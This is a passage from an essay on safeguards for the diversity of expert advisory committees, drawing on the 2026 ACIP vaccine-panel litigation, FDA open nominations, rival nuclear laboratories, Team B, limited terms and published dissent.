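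Some of the additions are reasonable. A toxicologist may know things about a vaccine's ingredients that a specialist in infectious diseases does not. Retsef Levi, the professor of operations management, told The Defender that the charter would bring a broader range of knowledge to the assessment of benefits and risks. Admitting anyone who knows about medicine is harder to defend, because almost every doctor in the country would qualify, including the psychiatrist and the emergency doctor.

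### The appeal

The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. Three appeal judges heard the case in Boston on 6 October 2026. Chief Judge David Barron told the lawyers, "It’s hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address," according to Cyprus Mail. Muyskens (2026) also reported that one judge could not tell what authority Murphy had relied on.

Malone and Glasspool Malone give a fuller account in *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, though Malone is one of the suspended members and has an interest in the result. They report that Barron pointed to the wording of the law Murphy used, which lets a court postpone an agency's action. Barron thought there was nothing left to postpone because the appointments had already taken effect.

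Another judge, William Kayatta, asked the doctors' lawyer, Andrew Pincus, whether the doctors would still have been harmed if the suspended members had met and adopted exactly the recommendation the doctors wanted. Pincus said they would, because the committee would still be unbalanced.

Kayatta's question applies to any attempt to enforce balance. If a lopsided committee does harm only when it gives bad advice, nobody can challenge it until the advice arrives, which may be too late in a programme on a transformative technology. If the imbalance is itself a harm, as Pincus argued, critics can challenge the committee earlier, but courts will then sometimes stop committees that would have given good advice.

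As far as news reports show, the appeal court had not ruled by early December 2026. The vaccine committee had not met since Murphy's order. The government told the appeal judges it feared a court would block any new members too, while Siri points out that Kennedy could have appointed a new committee at any time. On 30 October the health department invited nominations by 31 December. Demasi notes in *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP* that the department did not say whether it would replace the whole committee.

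The delay has affected patients. In August 2026 US regulators approved mFLUSIVA, a new flu vaccine from Moderna, for people aged 50 and over. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* explains that private insurers do not have to cover it because the committee has not recommended it. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who had to pay $40 for it. If the committee recommends a vaccine in January 2027, many insurers may not have to cover it until January 2029. FACA allowed a judge to stop a committee that was probably unbalanced, but only the official whose choices the judge had rejected could appoint a balanced one.

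### Open nominations and lay members

Agencies can also make committees more varied without waiting for a lawsuit. On 30 September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a nationwide search for advisers. Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026) describes two calls, one for experts who will vote as individuals and one for consumer representatives chosen with the help of consumer organisations.

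An open call makes it harder for one network to fill every seat with its acquaintances, and involving outside organisations takes part of the choice away from officials. But the agency can still pass over nominees whose opinions it dislikes, and people who expect that may never apply. Danielle Li suspected the same of researchers who face a biased panel. The agency is part of Kennedy's department, so its appointments should give some idea of how much difference an open call makes when the officials in charge have strong views.

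Lay members of an advisory committee can question whether a risk is worth taking, which is not a technical matter. The US government included lay members on its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which advised it on research that combines genetic material from different sources. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss the dangers of this research.

Lay members usually learn the subject from the experts they serve with, and may adopt those experts' assumptions along with the facts. Officials can reduce this risk by letting lay members call their own witnesses. It is also unclear who speaks for the public. In 2025 Kennedy removed medical organisations from the vaccine committee's working groups, calling them special interests, and the following year his new charter gave places to organisations that doubt vaccines. Each side could claim to represent patients and call the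 other side's groups lobbyists.

### Rival institutions

In 1952 the US government founded a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, which gave it a source of designs and advice besides Los Alamos.

Two laboratories catch more mistakes than one only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that each has a probability p of missing a flaw in a design, and that their failures have a correlation of ρ. The probability that both miss it is

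p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two laboratories each miss one flaw in five, and their misses are independent, both will miss 4 per cent of flaws. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 12 per cent. At a correlation of 1 it is 20 per cent, and the second laboratory the government pays for catches no flaws that the first missed.

Separate institutions can easily have correlated errors if they recruit from the same community, as the American and British AI safety institutes did. If a field has only a few dozen experts, a second institution may have to take its staff from the first, which leaves both weaker.

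Rival institutions can use different methods and still share the same aims. Livermore and Los Alamos both designed weapons, so competition between them could lead to better bombs but was unlikely to lead to an official case for having fewer. Europe's alternative to the American plans for converging technologies was more useful for comparing worldviews, because the European group started from different goals.

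### Organised opposition

A government that cannot afford a second institution can appoint a temporary team to argue against its own experts. In 1976, the US Central Intelligence Agency asked a group of outsiders, known as Team B, to challenge its analysts' view of the Soviet Union. The outsiders shared one outlook, and they overestimated Soviet strength.

Team B's mistake shows why an opposing team needs some variety of its own. An official who hears two conflicting estimates may settle on the average. When the two errors point in opposite directions, the average is better than the original estimate only if the opposing team's error is less than three times as large as the original error. Suppose the official estimate of an enemy's missiles is 10 too low. If the opposing team's estimate is 20 too high, the average is 5 too high. If the opposing team's estimate is 40 too high, the average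 is 15 too high, which is worse than the original estimate.

Nobody knows beforehand how large the errors are, so officials will learn more from the opposing team's reasons than from its estimate. They could ask the team to identify the assumption that makes the most difference and the evidence that would settle it, then require the original analysts to reply in writing. An opposing team gives critics a venue, which is one of Helen Longino's conditions for criticism, but the exercise is of little use unless somebody has to respond.

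### Limited terms

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, employs its programme managers for limited terms, so no manager can direct a line of research indefinitely. Azoulay and colleagues' study of the deaths of star scientists gives this practice some indirect support. However, a manager moving to another job is a much milder change than a death, and the successor may come from the same circle.

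The 1952 turnover on the General Advisory Committee is a closer example, because it changed the balance of nuclear advice without a hearing like the one Oppenheimer faced in 1954.

Limited terms also give officials a quiet way to drop critics. Elizabeth Blackburn believed this had happened to her on the President's Council on Bioethics. Staggering the terms makes this harder. If a committee has 16 members who serve eight-year terms, with two leaving each year, a president who fills every vacancy will have appointed half the committee after four years. With four-year terms and four members leaving each year, the same president will have appointed a majority by the end of the third year. Longer terms protect the committee from sudden change, but they also make it harder to replace a group that already dominates it.

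None of these safeguards works if officials can dismiss members before their terms end. Kennedy replaced the whole vaccine committee within days, and the doctors needed nine months to get an order against him.

### Recorded dissent

Publishing disagreements is one of the easiest ways to keep a programme open to several worldviews. The General Advisory Committee's two annexes on the hydrogen bomb and the first report of the President's Council on Bioethics showed officials where members disagreed.

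A programme could publish the most serious objections it receives, along with its replies. Readers would learn more from these than from a long list of contributors. The varied reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report* had a chance to object, but readers cannot tell from their names which objections they made or what the writers did about them.

Even a fair summary can cover the dissenters' main argument only briefly, as the Scientific Panel's did in 1945. Dissenters should therefore write their own section. In a secret programme, they could still write it for the officials who will make the decision, and historians could compare their forecasts with events once the papers are made public.

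| Device | What it protects against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty of balance | An official who packs an advisory committee | A judge suspended 13 vaccine advisers, but the appeal is undecided and the committee stopped meeting |
| Open nominations | Recruitment through a single network | Weak; the Food and Drug Administration's search is too recent to judge |
| Lay members | Experts deciding alone how much risk the public should bear | Mainly the argument that people who bear a risk deserve a say in it |
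| Rival institutions | Mistakes that everyone in one institution shares | Simulations and a few cases; the benefit depends on how independent the institutions are |
| Organised opposition | Assumptions that nobody inside has questioned | Team B shows that the opposition can be badly wrong too |
| Limited terms | Permanent control by one person or circle | Indirect support from research on star scientists, and the change of nuclear advisers in 1952 |
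| Recorded dissent | Officials who mistake a majority view for agreement | Reports on the hydrogen bomb and cloning made disagreements visible, with no clear effect on policy |
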